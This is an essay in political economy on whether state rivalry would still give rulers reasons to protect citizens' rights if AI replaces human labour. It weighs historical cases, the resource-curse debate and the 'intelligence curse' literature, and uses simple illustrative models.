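# Whether great-power competition in the age of AI would still reward protecting citizens' rights

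## Why rivalry between states has been thought to protect people

Great-power competition is the contest among the strongest states for security, wealth and influence. It includes war and the preparation for war, but also trade, technology and the search for allies. A long line of political thinkers has expected such contests to help protect people's rights, even though governments have often cited them as grounds for censorship, conscription and emergency rule. They reason that a ruler with rivals needs money, soldiers and skilled people, has to get most of these from the population, and so has a reason not to treat that population too badly.

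Artificial intelligence (AI) matters here because machines may come to supply what rulers have had to get from people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that their citizens are represented. The "intelligence curse" thesis extends a similar worry to firms. How much AI would change depends on which parts of the older argument rely on rulers needing people, and on which people those parts concern.

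### From a foreign threat to a concession at home

The argument is that when a rival becomes able to take a state's territory, trade or influence, the ruler needs more revenue, soldiers and skill. Farmers, merchants, young men and engineers have these things, and they can withhold them by hiding income, deserting, working badly, revolting or leaving the country. The ruler can get some of these things by force, but force is expensive and tends to produce poor work. At some point the ruler does better to concede something, such as a court that will hear complaints against the tax collector, a vote or a school. Each way that rivalry gives a ruler a reason to concede is a channel, and taxes, soldiers and skilled people are separate channels.

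This argument can fail at any step. A weak rival may not make a ruler need the people's support. A ruler with oil revenue or foreign aid can pay for an army without asking much of taxpayers, which is why *Laying the Foundations of the State* (Hanson 2019) contrasts states that depend on taxation with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource. People with nothing to withhold gain no concessions, and even when they do have something to withhold, a ruler may find it easier to repress them than to concede.

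In revolutionary France, war helped to extend political rights, though not smoothly. The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995), describes how the constitution of autumn 1792, adopted during a war, ended the distinction between "active" citizens, men of some substance who could vote, and "passive" ones, who could not. Wage-earners without property gained the vote, mainly because men liable for military service were thought entitled to help elect the government for which they risked their lives. Vagabonds, criminals and servants still had no vote, and women would wait until the 1940s. The wider vote did not produce enough willing soldiers. When the Republic called for a great levy of troops the following spring, resistance spread widely and part of the west rose in revolt. In Tilly's account, rulers demanded men and taxes, people resisted,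 and officials repressed, persuaded and bargained by turns. Citizenship, meaning rights and obligations that each side could enforce on the other, came out of that struggle over a long period.

### Selection, bargaining and attraction

People who say that competition keeps rulers honest may have any of three mechanisms in mind, and these need different things to be true.

Rivalry selects among whole states. Those that neglect their people lose wars, territory or influence, and those that remain have treated their people well enough to stay strong. Rulers don't have to intend or understand this. Hanson describes a school of thought in which war weeds out weaker states this way. But a harsh, well-organised state also survives selection, so the mechanism protects rights only to the extent that rights add to strength. Selection has also slowed down. Most borders since the Second World War have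 had international recognition, and dominant powers often defend them, as Hanson notes, so a badly governed state can last a long time. Selection would now have to act mostly through losing markets, losing allies and falling behind in technology.

Bargaining leads a ruler already in office to grant people rights in exchange for a resource he needs and they can refuse to provide. Hanson draws here on the political scientists Margaret Levi and Mick Moore. Levi argues that the form of taxation depends on the ruler's bargaining power relative to his subjects and on the cost of collection. Moore argues that dependence on taxes, representative government and strength against rival states reinforce one another, because taxpayers with a say comply more readily and their government can borrow more easily in an emergency. If Moore is right, a ruler who gives up some power at home by granting a political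 voice may become stronger against rival states.

Historians dispute how often rivalry between states protected people in this way. *Tilly Goes to Church* (Grzymala-Busse, 2024) challenges Tilly's wider claim that war made European states. It points out that taxation, courts and parliaments often arose long before the early modern wars that supposedly made them necessary, and that Germany and Italy stayed fragmented until the nineteenth century. *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis, 2015) argues that representation in England began as a duty that an already strong crown could impose, and that bargaining played a role mainly in the later extension of rights.

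Rivalry can also protect people without war or negotiation, because people and money move to safer places and rulers behave better to keep or attract them. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, traces this idea to the eighteenth century. Montesquieu hoped that the bill of exchange would restrain rulers. This was a written order to pay that let a merchant move wealth abroad without shipping coin. Once wealth could be moved unseen, sudden seizures were no longer profitable, and rulers had to govern more wisely than they had perhaps intended. Adam Smith called the owner of movable capital "properly a citizen of the world", who would take it elsewhere to escape a burdensome tax. The French statesman Turgot applied the idea to people, and in 1778 he expected the refuge America offered the oppressed to force European governments to be "just and enlightened".

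Attraction depends on people having somewhere else to go, so several states must be competing for the same people or the same money. Its protection is limited because it does the most for those who can move most easily.

### Exit and voice

Hirschman calls leaving "exit" and staying to try to change things, whether by protest, vote, strike or petition, "voice". The two do not always help each other. He observes that nineteenth-century emigration to America took many actual or potential reformers and revolutionaries out of Europe, and a study of Italy before the First World War found weaker socialist voting where emigration was higher. More speculatively, he suggests that these departures made it safer for European governments to extend the vote to those who stayed.

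Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turn Hirschman's idea into a small game, which makes it possible to say exactly when a government gives way. Suppose it has taken something from a citizen, perhaps a piece of property or a civil right. Set the value of that thing at 1. The citizen has three options:

- She can leave, which is worth E to her. Clark and colleagues count as exit any withdrawal of cooperation, including moving money abroad or working less.
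- She can put up with the loss, which is worth 0.
- She can protest, at a cost c. The government then either restores what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores her she decides again whether to leave or stay.

The government gets a further benefit, L, from a citizen who stays and cooperates. L may be her taxes, investment or political support.

Working backwards gives the solution. A citizen whom the government has ignored will leave only if E is greater than 0. If she would stay, the government can ignore her and keep both what it took and her cooperation, a total of 1 + L. If she would leave, the government gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way. It therefore gives way only if the citizen has somewhere better to go than her present position (E > 0) and it values her cooperation above what it took from her (L > 1).

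In an example with invented numbers, a government has taken away a citizen's right. The right is worth 1 to her, protesting lowers her payoff by 0.3, leaving is worth 0.2 to her, and her cooperation is worth 3 to the government. She protests and the government restores the right. If her cooperation is worth only 0.5, the government lets her leave. If it is worth 3 but the border is closed, so that leaving is worth less than nothing to her, the government can ignore her even though it needs her badly. (If leaving is worth more than 0.7, the value of the right minus the loss from protesting, she leaves without protesting.) When Clark and colleagues let the government move first, a government that needs a citizen who can credibly threaten to leave never takes the right away. Powerful people may therefore have no reason to protest, so a lack of protest is poor evidence about who has power.

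A technology that made citizens less useful to the government would lower L, and an open border would not make up for that. Rivalry can also move L and E in opposite directions. A foreign threat raises L because the government needs more from its people, but an invasion that puts a farmer's land at risk may lower E, because he cannot take the land with him and has good reason to pay for its defence. He may then pay without getting any concession.

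A ruler who badly needs people may try to make staying more attractive or may force them to stay. In the 1950s Ireland and East Germany both lost so many emigrants that their governments became alarmed. Ireland adopted a national plan in 1958 to develop the economy and keep people at home, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Hirschman also recalls an old theory that plentiful land encouraged lords to enslave workers, because the workers could otherwise leave and feed themselves. The Berlin Wall held emigration down for 28 years. Then in May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out, and large crowds of people who had seemed loyal protested in Leipzig and East Berlin. In the view of Clark and colleagues, the regime's retreat showed that it had depended on its citizens all along.

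### Which rights, and whose

"Rights" covers too much for an argument like this. Four kinds need separate treatment:

- Security of person and property means protection against killing, torture, arbitrary arrest and seizure.
- Civil liberties are the freedoms to speak, publish, worship, meet and organise.
- Political voice is a say in who governs and how, through elections or other binding consultation.
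- Claims to public provision are entitlements such as schooling, health care, pensions and income support.

Rivalry between states may encourage some protections and do nothing for others. Tilly compares regimes by how much of the population counts as citizens, how equal those citizens are, how far the government must consult them, and how well they are protected from arbitrary state action. He calls a regime with broad and equal citizenship but no consultation or protection a populist dictatorship. He also proposes different causes for these features. Mass recruitment of soldiers helps to broaden citizenship. Binding consultation depends on extensive domestic taxation, and on taxpayers having representatives when the government sets and collects the taxes. Protection from arbitrary action depends on alliances between established powerholders and large, weaker groups, and on civilian control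 of the military. Conscription can thus widen citizenship without making anyone safer from the police. Dictators can also place great stress on the bonds of citizenship, as Mussolini and Hitler did.

Mobile capital has a different bias, which favors its owners. They want secure property, and they can punish a government that seizes it by moving their capital abroad. But Hirschman observes that in his own time capital often fled countries that meant to tax the privileges of the rich or spread the gains from growth more evenly. Montesquieu welcomed the threat of capital flight as a check on despots, but the same threat could block public provision.

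In the game, L and E are specific to a citizen or group, so a government that depends on bankers may not depend on farm workers. Clark and colleagues add that owners of capital tend to have more influence than workers even where a government needs both equally, because capital moves more easily. A ruler in that position can concede less by offering selective protection, meaning legal security or privileges only for chosen investors, firms or experts. Rivalry would then reward protecting some people's rights, which is hardly what Turgot had in mind.

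### Strong states and secure rulers

Rulers often do not want what would make the state strong, although the argument so far has assumed that they do. They also want to prevent anyone at home from removing them. Measures that help with this can weaken the state against other states, and measures that strengthen the state can make its ruler easier to remove.

Armies are the clearest case, because a competent general with loyal troops is useful against a foreign enemy but dangerous to a dictator. Rulers protect themselves by setting up overlapping forces, restricting communication between the branches and promoting officers for loyalty over merit, which is known as *coup-proofing*. According to *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, these precautions make armed forces fight worse, and leaders who have taken them try to compensate when a foreign threat appears by seeking alliances or chemical, biological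 or nuclear weapons. A ruler who can get security from a weapon or an ally has less need to trust a large body of armed citizens, or to give them anything.

Economic growth can create the same conflict. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* presents a model in which elites may block innovation that would enrich the country because it erodes their own advantages. They do so when political competition is limited but they could still lose power. Elites seldom block development when they face strong competition or are so entrenched that change cannot dislodge them. Schools, independent courts and freedom to organise may likewise strengthen both the state and the ruler's opponents, so a ruler who fears losing power can rationally prefer a weaker state. Competition between states may eventually eliminate that state, but perhaps only after the ruler has died in office.

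### The contest at the end of 2026

The United States and China are the two main AI powers. Companies in both countries build AI models, which are computer systems that learn from large amounts of data to write, program, reason and carry out tasks. Training and running them takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to power them. Compute is expensive, and only a few firms can design or manufacture the most advanced chips. Few can develop the most capable models either, and the leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government that wants AI for its armed forces, intelligence services or economy therefore has to buy from such firms, subsidise them, regulate them or take control of them. A government without any of its own has to attract them or rely on another country's. Some people expect labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do most paid work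 better or more cheaply than people. Even if AI falls well short of that, the firms have a resource that rulers want and cannot easily get elsewhere, as merchants and taxpayers did in the older argument.

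## The argument that states will stop needing their people

If AI firms can supply what rulers used to get from merchants, workers and soldiers, rulers may have little reason to make concessions to anyone else. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2021 that widespread automation would undo the economic conditions in which democracy had spread. Kulveit and colleagues later described people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state together. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), which gave the idea its best-known name, argues that states and companies that get their income from AI lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) presents a more recent version of the argument in a review of research on why democracies arose and why they lasted.

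Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. States extended votes, schooling and legal protection to ordinary people largely because rulers and elites gained by it. They needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they feared revolt.
2. AI and robots will do almost all of this work better or more cheaply than people, including the work of soldiers and officials.
3. States will then get their revenue and military strength from AI and from the firms that own it.
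4. A state that gains nothing from its people's productivity will in time spend less on them and listen to them less, as many oil states do.
5. Elections, protest, law and moral conviction will be too weak to make up for the lost incentive.

The conclusion is that states will come to neglect most of their people, who will lose political power and perhaps their livelihoods too.

### Where the authors differ

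Garfinkel wrote about democracy on a timescale of centuries. He relied on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from voters and more to fear from denying people the vote. Industrialisation made voters less threatening to elites, because factories are harder to divide up than landed estates and factory owners benefit from tax-funded schools. It also made denying the vote more dangerous, because angry commoners are a greater threat in crowded cities and mass armies. On this view, full automation would reverse most of these changes. Elites would have more to lose from democracy, because people without work would live on welfare payments and might demand radical redistribution. They would also gain less from it, because they could use machines to suppress protests.

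Garfinkel first estimated an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming that people still largely governed themselves, and later lowered it to 65%. He based the forecast mainly on how rare democracy has been over five thousand years, and only partly on the economics. He also saw ways automation could help democracy. Very rich elites might be less reluctant to share, and machines that count votes and enforce laws might protect a democracy from tampering, although they could protect a dictatorship just as well.

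In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people gradually lose influence in several systems at once, without any elite deciding to cut them off, and each loss makes the others harder to resist. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour may also have AI that shapes what they believe, making it harder for them to organise. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough critical notes, agrees with them that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive in order to survive, and that this limit disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could be permanent and could even end in human extinction.

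Drago and Laine expect trouble much sooner, and they worry most about public provision. They say powerful organisations care about people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people affect whether the powerful stay in power. Drago and Laine want to preserve the first reason by building technology that keeps people useful, and the second by strengthening democratic institutions.

Von Knebel separates the reasons elites had for creating democracies from the reasons democracies then did well against autocracies, such as success in war and better use of information. He thinks automation could weaken both. He is less sure that people would lose services along with their political voice, because elites might keep providing a basic level of services to secure their own position, as the Gulf monarchies do. He suggests that autocracies of this kind could be the most stable.

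### Where rivalry comes in

*The Intelligence Curse* is mostly about how governments and companies relate to their own populations. It discusses competition between states in brief remarks on competitiveness, basic income and immigration, and at more length in a chapter on the social contract.

Drago and Laine give three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and the incentives that states face. By incentives they mean whatever would maximise states' "competitiveness against other states and/or their own power". They expect AI to make states richer, affect moral ideas in some complicated way, and reverse the incentives. An educated and fairly free population has made states more competitive, so geopolitics has benefited people even where governments were not especially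 kind, but it would stop benefiting them if AI replaced their labour.

That "and/or" matters because a state's strength and its ruler's security can depend on different things. AI could remove the need to educate people to keep the state strong, but a ruler worried about losing power could still have good reason to keep them content.

Drago and Laine also raise rivalry when they discuss a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A state could tax AI companies to fund one, but they warn that it might then fall behind other states. They give this risk one sentence, and its size depends on the kind of payment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states each start with an AI income of 100, and that every 100 they reinvest adds 20 to the next year's income. One state reinvests everything. If the other pays out a tenth of its income every year, it grows by 18% a year instead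 of 20%, so it is 15% behind after ten years and 40% behind after thirty. If it instead pays out a fixed 10 every year, it is 8% behind after ten years and never falls more than 10% behind. A state would therefore fall much further behind by giving its people a constant share of a growing economy than by guaranteeing them a fixed minimum. Even a 10% gap might frighten a government whose rival was closely matched.

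In a footnote, Drago and Laine say they expect states to admit fewer immigrants, because the main incentive for admitting them now is the economic benefit of their work. They also doubt that states would extend a basic income to non-citizens, so a person's prospects would depend even more on country of birth. This would weaken the part of the older argument that relied on countries attracting people, since a refuge like Turgot's America has to be willing to admit them. In the game that Clark and colleagues describe, AI could then reduce both the value of leaving to a citizen and the value of her cooperation to her government.

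In the chapter on the social contract, Drago and Laine follow a model by MacInnes and colleagues in arguing that states must adopt social structures that can compete with those of other states. A new technology may therefore force states into policies that leave their people worse off. Drago and Laine do not expect AI to lift this pressure soon. Abundance might soften it, but great wealth has not stopped states from competing so far. A single state or company might end the competition by dominating the world, but nobody could then correct it if it turned corrupt. New technology for cooperation could also help, but they expect machines to replace workers first.

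### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

No state has yet replaced its workforce with machines, so the evidence for neglect comes from rentier states. A government funded by oil gains little extra revenue from building a school. Drago and Laine write that such a government invests enough to extract the oil and get it to the ports, and has no financial reason to do more. Among economists and political scientists, the "resource curse" can mean slow growth, widespread poverty or lasting dictatorship in resource-rich countries.

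But rentier states differ widely in how they treat their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when autocrats who would rule for decades took power. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014 in resource rents, which are roughly what a resource earns beyond the cost of producing it. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle East average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period and remained above the sub-Saharan average of 89. Infant mortality normally excludes deaths after the first birthday, so if the labels are exact, the gap between the two countries was even wider than these figures show.

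Some recent writing on AI misses this difference. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to believe given Oman's low rate of child deaths, and it makes the comparison between oil states and AI look more settled than it is.

Eibl and Hertog do agree with Drago and Laine that a small group at the top can be expected to keep the money when nothing pushes it to share. They attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt. A ruler facing that threat would choose welfare over elections, they argue, because oil money lets him provide services while keeping control of policy. Oman is therefore a good example of a state that provides for its people without giving them much political voice.

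Drago and Laine put Norway's oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and call the country a resource miracle. They also quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden on why other countries may struggle to copy it: when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable bureaucracy, little corruption, working courts and an active press. *The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway with the Congo, but a reader commenting on the forum version objects that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference.

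Another problem is that the warning sign Drago and Laine propose, a change in where a government gets its revenue, does not show how that government will treat its people. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and if AI pushed that share up towards the levels of resource states, they would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold. Yet they report that Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of Congo about a third of its revenue from mining, and the two countries treat their people very differently. The share may still show how much a government needs its taxpayers.

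Norway is also a weak test of the thesis because its government gets 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and still depends on a working population. And an oil state with a dangerous neighbour may want healthy, loyal and skilled people for its defence, wherever its revenue comes from.

### Why AI might be worse than oil

Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, or the world stops buying it, so a far-sighted oil state has a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. They mention Saudi Arabia, which has tried to reform its treatment of women while diversifying its economy. AI does not run out and keeps improving, so a government that got its income from AI would have much less reason to prepare for a time when it needed its people again.

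Oil also replaces only the money that people provide. People still have to pump it, guard the wells, run the ministries and serve in the army, and they can strike, leak secrets, desert or join a coup. AI and robots could take over these jobs. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to detect nearly all serious threats to a regime, and they think cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. The Omani example therefore does not reassure them, because a ruler who built clinics to placate rebels could return to repression once rebellion was impossible.

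They even doubt that the economy would need people as customers. Companies could sell land, energy, chips and robots to one another and to governments, and produce whatever their owners wanted, such as a colony on Mars.

One difference between AI and oil could help citizens. Von Knebel points to research that links democracy to mobile capital. Rich people who can move their wealth abroad have less to fear from voters, because heavy taxes would drive the money away. Oil wells cannot move, which may be one reason oil states have stayed authoritarian. If AI wealth can move more easily, elites may be less afraid of democracy, although a democracy that cannot tax AI will have trouble paying for public services.

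### The dispute over the resource curse

Researchers dispute whether oil harms democracy at all. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had mistaken the effects of other differences between countries for an effect of resources. Conditions that long predate a country's oil might explain both its weak institutions and its dependence on oil. Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800, used methods that in effect compare each country with itself over time, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to support authoritarian rule.

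In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. For most of those two centuries, there was hardly any oil wealth to study. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per head before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate, or five times if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per head count as producers.

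Haber and Menaldo had also judged that at most eight of 53 countries that relied on resources might have suffered a resource curse, since most had become more democratic. Andersen and Ross reply that this is like judging a drug by looking only at people who took it. Countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy over the same years. Their case seems stronger for the period since about 1980, which most resembles the situation the AI writers have in mind.

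They attribute the change to a shift in who collected the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies took most of the oil rents in developing countries. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and oil began to hold back democracy only after rulers had the money themselves. If the pattern carries over to AI, its effect on democracy will depend heavily on whether governments or companies collect the profits. Drago and Laine expect governments to tax the companies and expect the companies to grow nearly as powerful as states. The oil evidence supports a worry about the governments but is much less informative about the companies.

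Andersen and Ross test whether oil makes a dictatorship less likely to become a democracy, not whether it makes an established democracy fail. Their findings also don't settle how oil affects public services. Eibl and Hertog report that most statistical studies find worse health or education in resource-rich countries, but that many of these studies compare countries with similar average incomes. Oil raises average income, sometimes drastically, so these studies compare a poor country that strikes oil with countries that grew rich more slowly and built hospitals along the way. A few studies that avoid this mistake find that resources improve human development.

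### Whether votes would outlast the need for voters

Drago and Laine accept that a strong democracy can escape the curse. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy beforehand did not. They worry that there are few such states, and that 2024 was the nineteenth year in a row in which freedom declined around the world. Von Knebel adds a finding that growth makes a democracy less likely to start sliding towards autocracy but does not protect it once the slide has begun. About a fifth of democracies that start to slide avoid a breakdown. So if AI brings rapid growth, it might do a lot to keep healthy democracies from sliding but very little to help those already in decline.

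Voters would also keep their formal powers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, responds to the fear of gradual disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could use those powers to redistribute income, especially to people who lose their jobs to automation. Taxing AIs might do less economic harm than taxing people, who may respond to a higher tax by working less.

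This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that losing a job means losing a vote, but it assumes that governments will keep obeying election results. They have done so partly because soldiers, police and officials would refuse to help a leader who ignored the results. If machines did those people's jobs, whoever controlled the machines could ignore a result more easily.

Still, Garfinkel's theory contains a reason to expect the vote to last. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites facing a revolt could promise better policies, but nobody would trust them to keep the promise once the danger had passed. Extending the vote makes the concession hard to take back. If people got the vote this way, it was meant to last after elites no longer needed to grant it. Garfinkel doubted that institutions could survive for centuries after the conditions that produced them had gone. But they may last for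 a few decades, which would give voters time to write new rules for who owns and controls AI.

The history behind the thesis is also less certain than it sounds. Von Knebel concentrates on democracies that rulers introduced or helped introduce, and largely leaves out revolutions. He also sets aside most of the influence of democratic neighbours and of earlier experience with political pluralism. Such a review will find that elites had reasons to democratise, but it cannot show how much those reasons mattered compared with the causes it left out. Garfinkel concedes that industrialisation does little to explain why India is a democracy and China is not. If rights came largely from other causes, they are less at risk when rulers stop needing their people.

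### How complete the automation has to be

Machines have been taking over jobs since the Industrial Revolution, yet average wages have risen. Garfinkel thinks this is because automating some jobs often raises the demand for people in the rest. He expects this effect to stop only as automation becomes nearly complete, so his argument depends on much more than AI that is very good at many things.

Drago and Laine cite a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over the remaining tasks. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the share of tasks that machines cannot do falls sharply and then stops falling, and wages drop but later recover. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a model by Restrepo in which workers' share of national income approaches zero as growing compute allows machines to do more and more of the valuable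 work. Its own model also allows for tasks for which humans remain essential, and in these AI can make people more productive. Much therefore depends on whether some valuable work will always need humans, which rapid progress in AI does not by itself settle.

Wages can also rise while labour's share of national income falls. If workers receive 60 out of a national income of 100, and AI raises that income to 2,000 while cutting their share to 6%, they receive 120. Their pay has doubled, but their wages have gone from most of the government's tax base to very little of it. People could live comfortably even though the state no longer needed them, which is roughly Drago and Laine's best case, a richer and more unequal Norway where people without capital can change very little.

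They answer those who expect some jobs to survive because customers prefer a human. Parents may well want human teachers, they say, but this does not give a government any incentive to pay for schools. This answer works if parents have no income and no influence over the government. If parents still have either, they will pay the teachers themselves or get the government to do it.

Critics have also questioned how these scenarios expect AI to develop. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI will progress without interruption. The commenter who objected to comparing Norway with the Congo makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Drago and Laine seem to need progress to stop when AI can do every job but is still not dangerous, with a few owners holding systems of about equal ability. Drago and Laine expect gradual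 progress, slowed by the pace of robotics, and several competing powers, but they do need a period in which machines can replace workers, soldiers and officials while people still give the orders. Garfinkel makes the same assumption openly. If AI systems took over government themselves, a human ruler's need for citizens would no longer be the main concern.

### If the premises about AI hold

If machines replaced nearly all work and states lived on income from the machines, a ruler could no longer make the state richer or stronger by making people more productive. He would lose one reason to protect them, but that alone would not give him a reason to harm them. Competition with other states could still give him a reason to treat them worse, as Drago and Laine warn, but only where treating them well made the state less competitive, as a costly basic income might.

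They acknowledge that an incentive does not make an outcome certain, because cultures, governments and institutions change slowly. But they believe that material incentives prevail in the long run, citing the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, and that industry later rewarded educated workers and freer scientists. Even if Morris is right, such changes take long enough to leave a good deal of time for politics.

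The loss would also affect some rights more than others. Schools and job training are the most exposed, since they cost money every year and AI would take away much of the return on them. Refraining from torture requires very little of a government, so indifference alone would not bring torture back. Free speech and elections have always made it easier to remove rulers, who tolerated them partly because freer populations were also more productive. If freedom no longer raised productivity, rulers would lose that reason to tolerate these rights but could still restrict them to stay in power.

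## A model of when competition favours free societies

A free society can become stronger and still lose out to harsher rivals if a new technology strengthens them even more. Morgan MacInnes and colleagues explored this possibility in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), and Drago and Laine follow their model. In international relations, "anarchy" usually means the absence of any authority above states.

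In the model, every form of society that technology makes feasible has a level of welfare (how well its people live) and a level of competitiveness (how well it competes with other states). A state has to pick a form that is competitive enough to survive, even if another form offers higher welfare, and new technologies change which forms are competitive enough. Drago and Laine, who adapt the model's diagrams, think most technologies have both strengthened states and made people better off. But a technology can also lower welfare, even while it makes better societies possible.

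Some invented scores show how. Suppose a society survives only if it is at least 80% as competitive as the strongest form available.

| Form of society | Welfare | Competitiveness | Survives before the new technology? | Survives after it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose federation | 8 | 3 | No | No |
| Old free state | 6 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Old harsh state | 2 | 5 | Yes | No |
| New free state | 9 | 7 | Not yet possible | No |
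| New harsh state | 3 | 10 | Not yet possible | Yes |

Before the technology arrives, the best available society is the old free state, with a welfare of 6. Afterwards, people know how to build a society that has a welfare of 9 and is more competitive than any before it. It still fails, because the new harsh state scores 10 for competitiveness and a society now needs at least 8 to survive. Everyone ends up with a welfare of 3. MacInnes and colleagues, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

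The result depends heavily on the assumption that a society must be at least 80% as competitive as the strongest to survive. If it needed to be only half as competitive, the new free state would survive comfortably and people could choose it. The gloomy conclusion therefore requires both a technology that favours harsh societies and a rivalry severe enough to eliminate the others.

### Bronze and iron

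MacInnes and colleagues take some of their examples from the ancient world. In Drago and Laine's summary, bronze weapons were highly effective but bronze was scarce, so a state could equip only a small elite of warriors in chariots. That elite dominated the battlefield, and power became more centralised. Later advances in metalworking made it possible to arm much of the population with iron. Massed infantry replaced the chariot elite, power spread out again, and economic inequality fell.

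Iron weapons helped ordinary men because a state that armed only a few could no longer beat a state that armed many. But a technology can make a ruler need more people without making him need them to be free. Assyria and Rome both fielded large armies with iron weapons while keeping slaves and treating conquered peoples brutally.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that the ability to automate labour could become the source of states' economic competitiveness. AI would be more like bronze if only a few firms could afford the necessary compute, and more like iron if it were cheap enough for anyone to run. But iron spears needed people to carry them, whereas cheap robots could give a state a mass army without arming most of its people.

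### When protecting rights pays

A small calculation gives a rough idea of when protecting rights would stop making a state stronger. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real country.

- s is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work.
- g is the gain in effective labour from protecting people's rights. They may be healthier and better educated, work harder because they expect to keep what they earn, and be less inclined to leave.
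- c is the cost of that protection as a share of output.

In the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard simplification in economics, an increase in labour raises output by less when the labour share is small. A state that protects its people multiplies its output by (1 + g)^s and then gives up the fraction c. Protection makes it stronger if

(1 + g)^s × (1 − c) > 1.

Suppose g is 10% and c is 2%. With a labour share of 0.6, the extra labour raises output by 5.9%, and the state is about 3.8% better off after paying for the protection. With a labour share of 0.1, the same extra labour raises output by only about 1%, and the state is about 1.1% worse off. The state breaks even at a labour share of about 0.21. The people and their rights are the same in each case, and only the share of labour in production differs.

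But rights may also attract capital, because investors like courts that enforce contracts and governments that do not seize factories. If protection draws in 5% more capital, output also rises by a factor of 1.05^(1 − s), which grows as the labour share falls. At a labour share of 0.1, the state gains about 3.4% instead of losing 1.1%. It would need only 1.2% more capital to break even.

This may not help citizens, because a ruler might attract the same capital with selective protection, such as a special court for foreign investors. Suppose selective protection costs only 0.2% of output and does nothing for workers. The table shows the change in output compared with protecting nobody.

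| Labour share | Rights for everyone, no extra capital | Rights for everyone, 5% more capital | Selective protection, 5% more capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +3.8% | +5.8% | +1.8% |
| 0.1 | −1.1% | +3.4% | +4.3% |

When the labour share is high, protecting everyone is clearly the better policy for the ruler. Protecting only the investors becomes better when the share falls below about 0.19, close to the original break-even point, and it is still better at 0.1. If both policies attract the same capital, the ruler's need for capital is no reason to protect everyone's rights.

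The need for capital would protect citizens only if investors insisted on rights for everyone, or trusted a country more when everyone had them. If selective protection drew in only 2% more capital, the state would gain about 1.6% at a labour share of 0.1, and rights for everyone would again be the better choice. Investors might well prefer rights for everyone, because a ruler who can take other people's property may find it hard to convince them that he will never take theirs. But they might be satisfied with a contract that a foreign court will enforce.

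### How far the numbers can be trusted

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that labour's share stays fixed however much labour or capital the economy uses. This is an odd assumption for AI, which matters here because it might reduce that share. But for a gain as small as 10%, the assumption has little effect on the labour share at which the state breaks even. That share would be about 0.20 if machines were a perfect substitute for workers, and 0.22 if they were a rather poor one (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5).

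The cost of protecting rights is a much bigger source of uncertainty. If it is 1% of output instead of 2%, the break-even labour share falls to about 0.11, and if it is 4%, the share rises to about 0.43. Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of an independent judiciary or a free press, especially since the main drawback for a ruler may be a greater risk of losing office, which national output does not measure. The cost also has to be compared with that of repression, which may require paying informers and riot police. If AI makes repression cheaper, protecting rights becomes relatively more expensive.

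The labour share can mislead too. The calculation assumes that workers earn roughly what they add to output. If their share falls because employers have become better at holding down wages, workers may still matter as much to the state as before.

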